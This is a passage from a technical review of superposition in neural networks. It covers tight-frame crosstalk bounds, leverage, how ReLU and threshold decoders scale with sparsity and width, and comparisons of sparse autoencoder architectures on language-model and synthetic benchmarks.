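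*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses the same triangle to show why crosstalk must be measured relative to the gain. Multiplying the three rows by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 reduces the largest off-diagonal entry from 1/2 to 1/20, apparently far below the bound, but it also shrinks the gains by the same factors. Dividing each row by its gain restores the original matrix.

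### Equal variance with unequal loss

Tight frames can differ greatly in loss when few features overlap. Borobia and colleagues give the extreme example of several copies of the same orthonormal basis. This is a unit-norm tight frame, so it attains the bound. But each vector represents one feature from every copy, and no decoder can tell which of them is active.

With two copies, each feature shares a dimension with one other. Reversing the vectors of the second copy makes each pair antipodal without changing the squared entries of W or σ². With identical vectors, the best output for each feature is half the sum of the two values, and the loss per feature is half the variance of a feature, or 0.0080 for p = 0.05. With antipodal vectors, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the loss per feature is p²/6, or 0.0004.

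The three-number formula covers neither arrangement, because in both a single feature causes all the crosstalk on each output. A matrix must therefore attain the bound and have no dominating entries to be optimal among symmetric solutions in the many-feature limit.

### How many optimal matrices there are

Two tight frames that differ only by a rotation or reflection of the narrow layer have the same inner products and therefore the same W. Dykema and Strawn, in *Manifold structure of spaces of spherical tight frames*, show that, apart from this, different unit-norm tight frames give different matrices. They also calculate the dimension of the whole family:

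(m − 1)(n − m − 1)

For 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, this is 99 × 899 = 89,001. Specifying an m-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space takes m(n − m) free parameters, which is 90,000 here. The diagonal entries of the projection onto the subspace always add up to m, so making them all equal imposes n − 1 conditions, which subtracts 999.

The formula gives zero for three vectors in the plane, where the triangle is the only solution apart from rotations and reversing some of the vectors. Five vectors in the plane have a two-dimensional family of solutions, which Dykema and Strawn identify as a closed surface with 25 holes. Regular pentagons are isolated points on that surface.

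If n and m have a common divisor greater than 1, some tight frames split into mutually orthogonal blocks, like those in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. Each block must have the same number of features per dimension as the whole. Frames that split form families of lower dimension. For example, two blocks, each with 500 features in 50 dimensions, together have 44,002 free parameters, about half as many as the full family.

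Cahill, Mixon and Strawn (2013), in *Connectivity and Irreducibility of Algebraic Varieties of Finite Unit Norm Tight Frames*, prove that the family is connected when m is at least 2 and n is at least m + 2. Any optimal W can therefore be changed continuously into any other without increasing the crosstalk variance at any point. They also show that every set of m vectors in a generic unit-norm tight frame is linearly independent, so identical and antipodal pairs occur only in exceptional frames. Two networks can have the same σ² but very different individual overlaps, so the overlap between two particular features may be an accident of training.

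### Why descent on total overlap doesn't get stuck

Gradient descent may not find a solution even when a large family of them exists. Benedetto and Fickus (2003, *Finite normalized tight frames*) studied the total squared overlap of n unit vectors, which they compared to the energy of charges that repel each other on a sphere. Finding the lowest energy of actual electric charges on a sphere is hard, apparently because there are exponentially many local minima. But Benedetto and Fickus proved that every local minimum of the total squared overlap is global. When n is at least m, these minima are the unit-norm tight frames.

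Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, start from the critical points of the total overlap, where descent could stop. Let S be the sum of the outer products zᵢzᵢᵀ. At a critical point, every vector is an eigenvector of S, so the vectors fall into groups in mutually orthogonal subspaces, and each group is a tight frame for its subspace. If the whole set isn't tight, the group with the largest eigenvalue has more vectors than its subspace has dimensions, so some combination of its vectors, with coefficients that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. Tilting each vector in the group towards a subspace with a smaller eigenvalue, by an amount proportional to its coefficient, then lowers the total overlap.

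Three vectors in the plane, two along the horizontal axis and one along the vertical, have a total squared overlap of 5. A small tilt of any one vector doesn't change this total to first order. But if the two horizontal vectors tilt in opposite directions by an angle θ, the total becomes 5 − 4 sin²θ + 8 sin⁴θ. It falls to 4.5 at 30 degrees, the minimum for three vectors in two dimensions. At that angle, the vectors form the colour triangle with one vector reversed.

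Mixon and colleagues also prove that, for complex vectors, continuous gradient descent leads to a tight frame from almost every starting point. *Auto-tuning Unit Norm Frames* (2012) proposes gradient descent on the total overlap as a practical way to make frames tighter.

The theorem assumes that every vector has length 1, but a network in training can shrink a vector to almost nothing. Training also minimises reconstruction error rather than total overlap. The theorem makes it plausible that networks that keep all their features end up near a tight frame, but doesn't prove that they do. It also gives no reason to expect networks to keep all their features.

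### Random directions

Even without training, the overlaps are fairly small. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1. If its direction is random, each has the same expected value, 1/m. The inner product with another, independent unit vector is a coordinate along that vector's direction, so its mean square is 1/m too. In a tight frame, the mean squared overlap between different vectors is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The ratio between the two is

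(n − 1)/(n − m) ≈ 1/(1 − ρ)

This is essentially the ratio of the factors given earlier, n/m for Gaussian encoders and n/m − 1 for tight frames, and it approaches 1 as the number of features per dimension grows.

This comparison assumes that the decoder is the encoder's transpose. In the model of Cowsik and colleagues, the decoder is a separate matrix and can compensate for some of the unevenness of a random encoder. How much it can compensate depends on a quantity called leverage.

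### Leverage and excess crosstalk

Let φᵢ be the vector that the encoder assigns to feature i, and let S be the sum of all the outer products φᵢφᵢᵀ, which must be invertible. The decoder reads feature i by taking the inner product of the narrow layer's contents with some vector g. Fixing the gain at 1 means that g·φᵢ = 1. The squared crosstalk entries in that row then add up to

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (g·φⱼ)² = gᵀSg − 1

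Minimising this under the condition on the gain is a standard problem, and the solution is

g = S⁻¹φᵢ/hᵢ, where hᵢ = φᵢᵀS⁻¹φᵢ

The number hᵢ is the leverage of feature i, and the smallest possible sum is 1/hᵢ − 1. Borobia and colleagues point out that the same calculation has been known in signal processing since Capon's 1969 work.

Leverage is a feature's effective share of a dimension. A feature with leverage 1 has a dimension to itself and no crosstalk. In the colour triangle, S is 3/2 times the identity, so each feature has leverage 2/3 and a minimum sum of 1/2, as before. The leverages of all n features add up to the trace of S⁻¹S, which is m, so one feature's leverage can grow only if others shrink.

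Let c = m/n be the mean leverage. Expanding the square on the right and using the fact that the leverages add up to m gives the identity of Borobia and colleagues:

Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − n²/m = Σᵢ (hᵢ − c)²/(c²hᵢ)

The left-hand side is the excess over the rank-trace bound when every row of the decoder is optimal. The right-hand side measures how unevenly the features share the dimensions. This measure is zero only when every feature has leverage m/n, so an encoder can attain the bound only if all its features have equal leverage.

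Dividing by hᵢ gives the most weight to features with small leverage. Suppose half the features have leverage 0.15 and half have 0.05, so the mean is 0.1. The sum of squared crosstalk entries is then 5.7 for each feature in the first half and 19 for each in the second. The average is 12.3, compared with 9 if every feature had leverage 0.1.

Random vectors have almost equal leverage when n and m are large. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random encoders with between 4.5 and 85 features per dimension, and all of them came within 0.05 percent of the bound with the best linear decoder. The excess of 1/(1 − ρ) for random directions therefore comes almost entirely from using the transpose as the decoder. Closeness to the bound is not evidence that training has found a special arrangement. However, Borobia and colleagues found less even leverage in all 40 decoder matrices they examined from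 released models and dictionaries.

The bound and the identity reduce the choice of weights to dividing m dimensions among n features. Any division is possible as long as no feature has a leverage above 1. With a linear decoder and the best gain, the error of a feature with leverage h is its variance times 1 − h. The total error is then the same for every division, which explains why quite different matrices reached the same linear optimum. With a ReLU, the error is a curved function of h. Equal shares give the lowest loss if that function is convex. Otherwise, the loss may be lower when some features get more than m/n and the rest are dropped, even if all the features are identical.

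## Theory: how the loss falls with sparsity and width

For rare features and a narrow layer, the smallest possible crosstalk variance σ² is about p/(3ρ), where p/ρ is the average number of active features per dimension. Crosstalk overwhelms the feature values when this ratio is large, but a bias can remove most of it when the ratio is small. Cowsik and colleagues substituted the smallest σ² into the three-number loss and found that the loss per feature stays near p/3 when ρ is far below p, and falls to the order of (p²/ρ) log(1/p) when ρ is far above p.

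### Fewer dimensions than active features

When ρ is far below p, the sum x + ν contains almost no information about x. The best gain is E[xR]/E[R²], where R is the output before multiplication by the gain. Since R depends almost entirely on crosstalk, the best gain is close to zero and the output is nearly constant. Always outputting zero gives a loss of p/3, and always outputting the mean lowers this only slightly when p is small.

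The ReLU doesn't help in this regime. A network can match the best linear loss, (1 − ρ) times the variance of a feature, with a gain of ρ and a bias of (1 − ρ)p/2. Before the ReLU, its outputs have a mean of p/2, and crosstalk gives them a standard deviation of about √(pρ/3). If ρ is much smaller than p, the standard deviation is much smaller than the mean, so nearly all the outputs are positive and the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

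The loss is still high when there is one dimension per active feature. At ρ = p = 0.001, σ is 0.58, and the best symmetric solution has a loss less than 1 percent below p/3. (Below a critical width, a network does better by dropping some features altogether.)

### More dimensions than active features

When ρ is far above p, σ is small compared with a typical feature value. Crosstalk is still a problem because almost all features are inactive, and each of them has an output that should be zero. With a gain of 1 and no bias, the loss is about σ²/2, which is at least p(1 − ρ)/(6ρ). For any ρ below 1/3, that is worse than always outputting zero. Reducing the gain helps a little. With the best gain and no bias, the loss is about

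(p/3) × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

compared with (p/3) × (1 − ρ) for a linear network.

The large improvement comes from a negative bias. Suppose the gain is 1 and the bias is −tσ, so that an inactive feature's output is positive only if its crosstalk exceeds t standard deviations. Cowsik and colleagues show that the error of an inactive feature is then at most

L_off ≤ (σ²/2) e^(−t²/2)

An active feature with value u has an output of u + ν − tσ, as long as that is positive. Its expected squared error is the variance of the crosstalk plus the square of the shift:

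L_on ≈ σ² + t²σ²

A larger t lowers the error of inactive features very quickly and raises the error of active features slowly. Inactive features are about 1/p times as numerous, so t has to be large enough to reduce e^(−t²/2) to about p. This gives t = √(2 log(1/p)), where log is the natural logarithm. The contributions to the loss are then:

| Source of error | Contribution to the loss per feature |
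|---|---|
| Crosstalk that gets past the bias on inactive features | at most pσ²/2 |
| Crosstalk on active features | pσ² |
| Downward shift of active features | 2pσ² log(1/p) |
| Active features too weak to get past the bias | of order p(tσ)³ |

The shift is the largest of these when p is very small. With σ² = p/(3ρ), it contributes (2/3)(p²/ρ) log(1/p), which matches the order that Cowsik and colleagues found.

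The same calculation appears in statistics, in the problem of estimating a sparse list of numbers from noisy measurements. A standard method is soft thresholding, which moves every measurement towards zero by a fixed amount, the threshold, stopping at zero. If a fraction ε of the numbers are nonzero and the noise has standard deviation τ, *Statistical Estimation* (2014) gives the best threshold for small ε as about τ√(2 log(1/ε)) and the worst-case error as about 2ε log(1/ε)τ². Replacing ε with p and τ² with p/(3ρ) gives (2/3)(p²/ρ) log(1/p) again. The worst case occurs when the nonzero numbers are extremely large, so that each is shifted by the full threshold.

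### The constant, and where the logarithm comes from

Soft thresholding leaves the gain at 1, but a trained network can increase it. Guo and colleagues include this in their derivation and obtain a smaller constant. If 1 ≪ pn ≪ m ≪ n, and σ_v² is the variance of an active feature's value, the loss per feature is

L ≈ 2σ_v² (p²/ρ) log(1/p)

When ρ isn't very small, the right-hand side has an additional factor of 1 − ρ.

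The derivation treats the shift as a regression problem. The bias lowers every active value by the same amount tσ, while a gain above 1 raises large values more than small ones. The best gain balances the two:

a − 1 = tσ × E[v]/E[v²]

Here v is the value of an active feature. The remaining squared error from the shift is t²σ² × σ_v²/E[v²]. The crosstalk variance σ² is pE[v²]/ρ, so E[v²] cancels, and multiplying by p gives the formula.

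For values that are uniform on [0, 1], σ_v² is 1/12 and E[v²] is 1/3. The higher gain therefore removes three quarters of the squared shift, and the loss is

L ≈ (1/6)(p²/ρ) log(1/p)

For such values, the best gain is also 1 plus 1.5 times the size of the bias. Cowsik and colleagues' network with 512 features and p = 0.045 has biases of about −0.18, so the predicted gain is 1.27. The measured gains are about 1.29.

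The logarithm therefore arises because a fixed bias has to separate active from inactive features. If every active feature had the same value, the network could undo the shift completely. Ivanitskiy and colleagues come close to this in an example that stores 50 on–off features in 25 dimensions using an equiangular tight frame, with six features active. Subtracting 6/7 from all the outputs leaves only those of the six active features positive, but makes them too small. Multiplying by 7/3 brings them back close to 1. When the values vary, no single gain can restore them all, because a weak feature loses a larger share of its value than a strong one. Guo and colleagues found that the loss in their trained networks rises with σ_v² when the mean value stays the same, as the theory predicts.

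Relative to the loss from always outputting zero, the loss for uniform values is about

½ × (p/ρ) log(1/p)

This is small only when ρ is well above p log(1/p), a stronger condition than being above p. At p = 0.001, the formula reaches 1 at ρ = 0.0035, or 3.5 dimensions per active feature. The formula no longer applies that close to the boundary, but it indicates where the loss begins to fall rapidly. As features become rarer, this point moves towards zero width. Accordingly, in the loss curves of Cowsik and colleagues, the loss of very sparse features drops almost as soon as the layer has any width.

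The formula also shows how little it costs to add features that are rarely active. Summed over all features, the error for one input is

2σ_v² × (pn)²/m × log(1/p)

With the number of active features and the width fixed, the error grows only logarithmically with n, the number of possible features. For 50 active features and 1,000 dimensions, it is about 2.2 with 10,000 possible features and 4.1 with a million, compared with 16.7 for always outputting zero. A hundredfold increase in the number of possible features less than doubles the error, while doubling the number of active features almost quadruples it.

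Experiments by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* also support the inverse dependence on width. They trained networks with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, using a modified weight decay to keep the feature vectors at roughly unit length. The loss was then close to inversely proportional to m for a wide range of frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the squared overlap between vectors, which is about 1/m. Their inputs usually had only about one active feature on average, too few for Gaussian crosstalk. The crosstalk variance falls as 1/m whether or not the crosstalk is Gaussian, so the inverse dependence on width applies more widely than the bias of √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations, which is only right for Gaussian tails.

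### A worked example

Suppose p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, with feature values uniform on [0, 1]. For example, there could be 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, with an average of 100 active. The crosstalk variance is at least 0.0030, so σ is at least 0.055. The table gives the lowest loss per feature for several kinds of decoder. For the two ReLU networks, we assume the crosstalk is Gaussian with this minimum variance.

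| Decoder | Loss per feature |
|---|---|
| Always outputs zero | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Linear | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ReLU without a bias | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ReLU with a bias | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The leading term is (1/6) × 10⁻⁵ × log 1000, or 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. Minimising the full three-number loss numerically gives almost the same value, with a gain of 1.26 and a bias of −0.20. The bias lowers the loss by a factor of more than 20, and without it the ReLU does little better than a linear decoder.

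The remaining error in the numerical solution has three sources. Inactive features contribute 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, although they make up 99.9 percent of all features. Crosstalk on active features contributes 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Systematic distortion of active values contributes 6.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than half of the total. On average, the output is almost zero for a feature with value 0.1, 0.43 for one with value 0.5, and 1.06 for one with value 1.

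The close agreement between the leading term and the full calculation is partly a coincidence, because two errors cancel. The leading term overestimates the distortion, since it uses a threshold of √(2 log(1/p)) = 3.7 standard deviations when the best threshold is 2.9, and it leaves out the other two contributions. With ρ still at 0.1, the leading term is about a quarter too low at p = 0.01 and about 13 percent too high at p = 0.0001. Including the factor of 1 − ρ removes most of the error at p = 0.0001. The formula is a good guide to how the loss changes with p and ρ, but its constant is only approximate at realistic sparsities.

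The Gaussian assumption makes the predicted loss slightly too high, and Guo and colleagues traced this to the shape of the crosstalk distribution. They trained networks whose vectors were constrained to have the same length, and reconstructed the distribution from the measured overlaps. Its variance was at the theoretical minimum, but it was skewed, with a lighter positive tail than a Gaussian. The predicted loss agreed closely with the measured loss when they used this distribution instead of the Gaussian. The skew depends mainly on m/n and vanishes as m/n goes to zero.

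### A theorem for odd powers

Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the analysis by Cowsik and colleagues as heuristic. The analysis assumes symmetric weights based on experiments, and it doesn't rule out a lower loss with asymmetric weights. The theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues is rigorous, but it doesn't give the average squared error.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove bounds on the squared error for a model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, z^k with k = 1, 3, 5 and so on, and has no bias. The decoder is the transpose of the encoder. Active features take values from a distribution symmetric around zero.

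A power above 1 can suppress crosstalk without a bias because it shrinks small numbers much more than large ones. Cubing, for example, leaves 1 unchanged but turns 0.1 into 0.001.

Let Δ be the largest possible reduction in the total loss, summed over all n features, compared with always outputting zero. Without overlap between features, Δ is of order pm, and a linear decoder does no better. For odd powers, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that, if m is large enough and n is greater than m^k,

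C₁ min(p m^k, m p^(1/k)) ≤ Δ ≤ C₂ p m^k

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on k and the distribution of the values. If that distribution is strongly log-concave, which roughly means that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere about as much as a Gaussian's, they also prove that

Δ ≤ C₃ m

The first upper bound follows from rewriting the decoder as a linear one. Before the k-th power is applied, each output is a weighted sum of the m numbers in the narrow layer. Its k-th power is a weighted sum of products of k of those numbers, and there are m^k such products. The decoder is therefore linear in these m^k products, each of which can remove at most one feature's worth of error. The second upper bound, C₃m, comes from how much any decoder could recover about the input from m numbers, so it doesn't depend on the activation function.

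For the lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct m^k unit vectors whose inner products are all at most a constant times 1/√m. The k-th power reduces an overlap of this size to about m^(−k/2). A single active feature therefore causes a squared error of about m^(−k) on each of m^k outputs, so the total stays bounded. If p is greater than m^(−k), too many features are active at once to use all m^k vectors, so the construction represents only about m p^(1/k − 1) features and drops the rest.

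The upper and lower bounds agree up to constants when p is at most m^(−k). Both are then of order p m^k, which is m^(k−1) times a linear decoder's reduction. For cubes (k = 3) and 100 dimensions (m = 100), this factor is 10,000, but achieving it requires a firing probability of at most one in a million and more than a million features.

For larger p, the bounds are further apart. In the same example with p = 0.0001, they are 4.6 and 100, not counting the constants, while the linear reduction is of order 0.01. Superposition clearly helps at this sparsity, but the theorem leaves a wide range for how much. The bounds are close again only when p is close to 1. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also optimised networks numerically with cubes, 6,000 features, and 10 or 15 dimensions. The reduction was proportional to p at small p, as the theorem predicts, but the results at larger p didn't show which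 bound is closer to the actual reduction.

This theorem doesn't confirm the (p²/ρ) log(1/p) formula for ReLU networks. An odd power can't use a bias to set the outputs of inactive features to zero, as a ReLU can, and it distorts active values much more. Without crosstalk, a ReLU reproduces positive values exactly, while a cube with the best gain removes only 60 percent of the error for a feature whose active values follow a zero-mean Gaussian.

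The theorem also applies to much narrower layers. It requires n to be greater than m^k, so ρ must be below m^(1−k), which is 0.0001 when k = 3 and m = 100. The ReLU analysis holds ρ fixed as n grows, which eventually violates this condition for every power above 1. The theorem bounds the reduction in the loss, not the loss that remains. If n is much larger than m^k, even the greatest possible reduction is a small part of the total loss. The ReLU formula describes the opposite case, in which the network has removed most of the loss, and gives the rate at which the rest goes to zero.

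## Theory: what a better decoder could gain

In the worked example with 100,000 features, more than half of the ReLU network's error came from its bias distorting active values. Another function might distort them less, but it couldn't remove the crosstalk. Cowsik and colleagues prove that any function acting on each output separately has a loss of at least order p²/ρ, even if the decoder also receives the set of active features.

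### The error of the best separate function

For an active feature with value u, the decoder has only the number y = u + ν to work with, after division by the gain. A decoder that treats the outputs separately applies some function f to y. Its expected squared error is smallest when f(y) is the average of u over all cases that give the same y. The remaining error is the average conditional variance:

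L_on ≥ E[Var(u | y)]

Given y, u follows a Gaussian distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ, cut off at 0 and 1. Cowsik and colleagues find a lower bound on its variance when y lies between σ and 1 − σ. They split the values of u into those within σ of y and those further away. By the law of total variance, the conditional variance is at least the probability of the near group times the variance within it. That probability is at least 0.68, because the cut-offs remove values only from the far group. The variance within the near group is 0.29σ², so the conditional variance is at least about 0.2σ². If σ is at most 1/4, y lies in the required range at least 45 percent of the time, so L_on is at least 0.09σ².

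These constants are pessimistic. When σ is small, the cut-offs matter only for values close to 0 or 1, and the conditional variance is close to σ² almost everywhere. A fraction p of the features is active, and σ² is at least about p/(3ρ), so the loss is at least about

pσ² ≈ p²/(3ρ)

The bound includes no error from inactive features, so it covers selection rules as well as activation functions. One selection rule is to keep the k largest outputs and set the rest to zero.

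The constant depends on Gaussian crosstalk. Antipodal pairs, which store two features per dimension, have a loss of p²/6 per feature. This is half of pσ² at the same width, but still of order p²/ρ.

### A hard threshold removes the logarithm

The ReLU's loss is of order (p²/ρ) log(1/p), but the bound for elementwise functions has no logarithm, so the ratio between them grows without limit as features become rarer. Cowsik and colleagues' wording in the body of the paper, "up to logarithmic factors", is therefore accurate, unlike their abstract's claim that other elementwise functions can "at best improve the model's performance by a constant factor".

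The gap could simply mean that the bound is too low. A short calculation with a hard threshold shows that it isn't. This function outputs y when y is above tσ and zero otherwise, so it doesn't shift the values that it lets through. For small p and a threshold of several standard deviations, its loss has three parts:

| Source of error | Contribution to the loss per feature |
|---|---|
| Crosstalk on active features | pσ² |
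| Inactive features whose crosstalk exceeds the threshold | σ²[tφ(t) + 1 − Φ(t)] |
| Active features too weak to reach the threshold | pσ³t³/3 |

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best threshold, at which φ(t) = pσ. The contribution of inactive features is then about pσ³t, and the total is

L ≈ pσ² × (1 + σt + σt³/3)

As p falls with ρ fixed, t grows only as the square root of a logarithm, while σ shrinks in proportion to √p. The bracket therefore approaches 1, and the loss approaches the lower bound. This requires ρ to be well above p log³(1/p), so that few active features fall below the threshold.

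The next table compares several decoders at ρ = 0.1, assuming Gaussian crosstalk with the smallest possible variance. It gives each loss as a multiple of pσ².

| Decoder | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the best gain and bias | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Hard threshold | 2.6 | 1.15 |
| Best separate function | 2.3 | 1.14 |
| Best separate function, if it also knows which features are active | 0.9 | 1.0 |

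At p = 0.001, a hard threshold's loss is about a third lower than the ReLU's, and no separate function can do much better. When features are active one time in a million, the ReLU's loss is more than five times the hard threshold's. The claim of a constant factor is therefore wrong as p approaches 0, but roughly right at moderate sparsity.

### Decoders that use all the outputs

The bound doesn't apply to a decoder that combines information from different outputs. Suppose such a decoder is told which k features are active. The narrow layer then gives m linear equations for the k unknown values, and the decoder can recover them exactly if the k feature vectors are linearly independent. In the worked example, there are 10,000 equations for about 100 unknowns. A separate decoder given the same information still has an error of pσ² per feature, because it uses the information only to switch off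 the outputs of inactive features.

Methods from compressed sensing find which features are active as well as their values. According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, sparse optimisation needs a width of order k log(n/k) to recover every input with k active features exactly, provided the encoder meets certain conditions. For 100 active features out of 100,000, k log(n/k) is about 690. The example has 10,000 dimensions, far more than that, yet the ReLU decoder's error is still 3.5 percent of the error from always outputting zero.

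Joint decoding works only if the encoder's weights spread the overlap over many features, as the symmetric solutions do. If the encoder uses antipodal pairs instead, no decoder can recover both values of a pair when both features are active, because the narrow layer stores only their difference.

It also needs more computation, since the decoder solves an optimisation problem for every input. In a common method, iterative soft thresholding, the first step for nonnegative features is the ReLU decoder with a gain of 1. The next step subtracts the current reconstruction from the contents of the narrow layer, reads every feature again from the remainder, and adds back that feature's current estimate. The crosstalk now comes from the errors in the estimates, which are much smaller than the features.

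In the worked example, the first pass leaves errors whose mean square is 29 times smaller than that of the features. If the errors behaved like independent features, the crosstalk's standard deviation would fall from 0.055 to about 0.010 on the second pass. More passes could lower it further. Engineers can also build a fixed number of such steps into a network and train its weights, which is called *learned* iterative thresholding. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that this method matches in 10 to 20 layers the quality that FISTA, the standard accelerated method, reaches in more than 100 iterations.

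### Sparse autoencoders that read features in one pass

Cowsik and colleagues draw a conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent a language model's activations using a few directions from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder's encoder does the job of the superposition model's decoder, because it reads feature values out of a narrower layer. The sparse autoencoder's decoder then only adds up the corresponding directions.

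The standard encoder is a linear map with a bias and a ReLU. Several variants change the last step. JumpReLU is a hard threshold with a learned cut-off for each entry. TopK keeps the k largest entries, and BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active entries than others. A gated encoder decides separately whether an entry is active and how large it is. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that a trained gated encoder is equivalent to JumpReLU. In the paper's example, crosstalk has a standard deviation of 1 and active values lie around 2. A hard threshold can block much of the crosstalk without changing the values near 2, whereas a ReLU lowers them.

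*AbsTopK* (2025) describes each of these encoders as a single step of an iterative solver that penalizes active entries. ReLU corresponds to a penalty on the total size of those entries, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to a penalty on their number. All of these encoders estimate each feature from one number and at most select among the results, so Cowsik and colleagues expect such changes to bring only modest gains. They note that in earlier experiments the errors of different architectures fell similarly with size and differed mainly by a constant.

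More recent measurements mostly fit this expectation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) includes mean squared errors for ReLU and TopK autoencoders with similar numbers of active entries:

| Active entries (ReLU / TopK) | ReLU error | TopK error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 / 40 | 3.68 | 2.50 | 1.5 |
| 79 / 80 | 3.04 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| 336 / 320 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 2.9 |

The activation function may not account for the whole difference. About a quarter of the ReLU dictionaries' entries never fired in the evaluation, whereas nearly all entries of the TopK dictionaries in the first two rows fired.

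*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven architectures, using more than 200 autoencoders trained on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. With fewer than 100 active entries, BatchTopK preserved the language model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and gated encoders, and ReLU came last. Between 100 and 500 active entries, most differences were small, although ReLU still did worse. Better reconstruction didn't reliably mean better features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct the input from each of several nested parts of the dictionary, were mediocre at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures at the usual sparsities.

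These ratios are similar to the factor of 1.5 between a ReLU and a hard threshold at p = 0.001, but they don't test that calculation. They measure errors in reconstructed activations, because nobody knows the true feature values in a language model. Each architecture also learned its own dictionary.

### Encoders with several steps

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder can't recover all sparse inputs exactly, even when compressed sensing can. The n numbers that enter its nonlinearity always lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, and an elementwise function can't turn that subspace into the full set of sparse inputs. The paper calls this shortfall the amortisation gap because the encoder saves computation by learning one rule for all inputs.

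They tested this on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the feature values, iterative sparse coding produced values whose correlation with the true ones was more than 10 percent higher than for the one-pass encoder. The results on GPT-2, an early language model, were less clear:

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Mean number of active entries |
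|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 36 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 |

The iterative encoder had the largest error but used about half as many entries as the one-pass encoder, so the comparison doesn't settle which was better. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised the iterative encoder for this scale. The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error and fewer active entries than the one-pass encoder, and its features were easier for another language model to explain.

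Matching pursuit, another iterative method, picks the dictionary direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder around it and trained it on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 directions, it reconstructed the images better than four one-pass architectures at every sparsity tested. With ten active entries, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its dictionary contained more strongly overlapping directions, but those it selected for any one image overlapped less.

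The advantage in reconstruction carries over to language models. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained matching pursuit autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with about 85 and 265 active entries. They explained more of the activations' variance than BatchTopK or Matryoshka autoencoders with the same number of active entries, but their individual entries were worse at detecting known concepts, and general features more often failed to fire when a more specific one was active. Most of them took about 24 hours to train, compared with about 2 hours for a conventional autoencoder, because each matching pursuit step takes as much computation as a complete one-pass encoding.

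### When the dictionary is unknown

The guarantees of compressed sensing assume that the decoder is given the feature directions. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them, so a more powerful encoder may lower the reconstruction error even when the learned directions are wrong.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features had unequal frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy, and an average of 34 were active at once. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap between features, its reconstruction improved while its feature directions and detections got worse. The other architectures' reconstructions got worse, as expected. Matching pursuit had apparently learned to exploit the overlap.

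Results on the same benchmark suggest that reading features in one pass is not the main obstacle. The best autoencoder detected the true features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, and they also work in one pass, with one linear reading and one threshold per feature. The autoencoders had no labels and only 4,096 dictionary entries for the 16,384 features, so their entries tended to mix several features.

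A few extra steps may still help. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) used the AI model Claude to search for better autoencoders on this benchmark. A learned encoder that runs for a few iterations, combined with several training changes, raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97. With more than three iterations, reconstruction improved further, but the entries no longer tracked the true features well. Early tests on language models gave mixed results, and the setting that had worked on artificial data seemed to fail there.

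Improving only the encoder has had mixed results too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which FISTA, applied to the fixed dictionaries of trained autoencoders, didn't close the gap in feature recovery. It also cites work on Pythia-160M in which iterative encoding made features more selective. Using a dictionary that is quick to build can cancel the benefit of a better encoder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) combines matching pursuit with a dictionary of stored activations. It trains in about 1 percent of the time a sparse autoencoder needs, but usually reconstructs activations less well.

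Unequal features also change the comparison between decoders. The best hard threshold depends on how often a feature fires. For σ = 0.1, it rises from 2.7 standard deviations at p = 0.1 to 4.6 at p = 0.0001. A decoder with a separate threshold for each feature can adjust for this, but a rule that keeps the k largest entries applies the same cut-off to every feature unless the features' biases compensate for the difference. If a few frequent features cause most of the crosstalk, a joint decoder could also gain a lot by estimating and subtracting only those features.

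Correlations between features affect the lower bound, because the conditional-variance argument assumes that ν carries no information about u. When two features tend to occur together, crosstalk from one is evidence that the other is active. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features help to reconstruct each other in this way. With such correlations, the bound for independent features can be too high, and even a one-pass decoder may do better than p²/(3ρ).

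## Constructed weights: the Persian rug matrix

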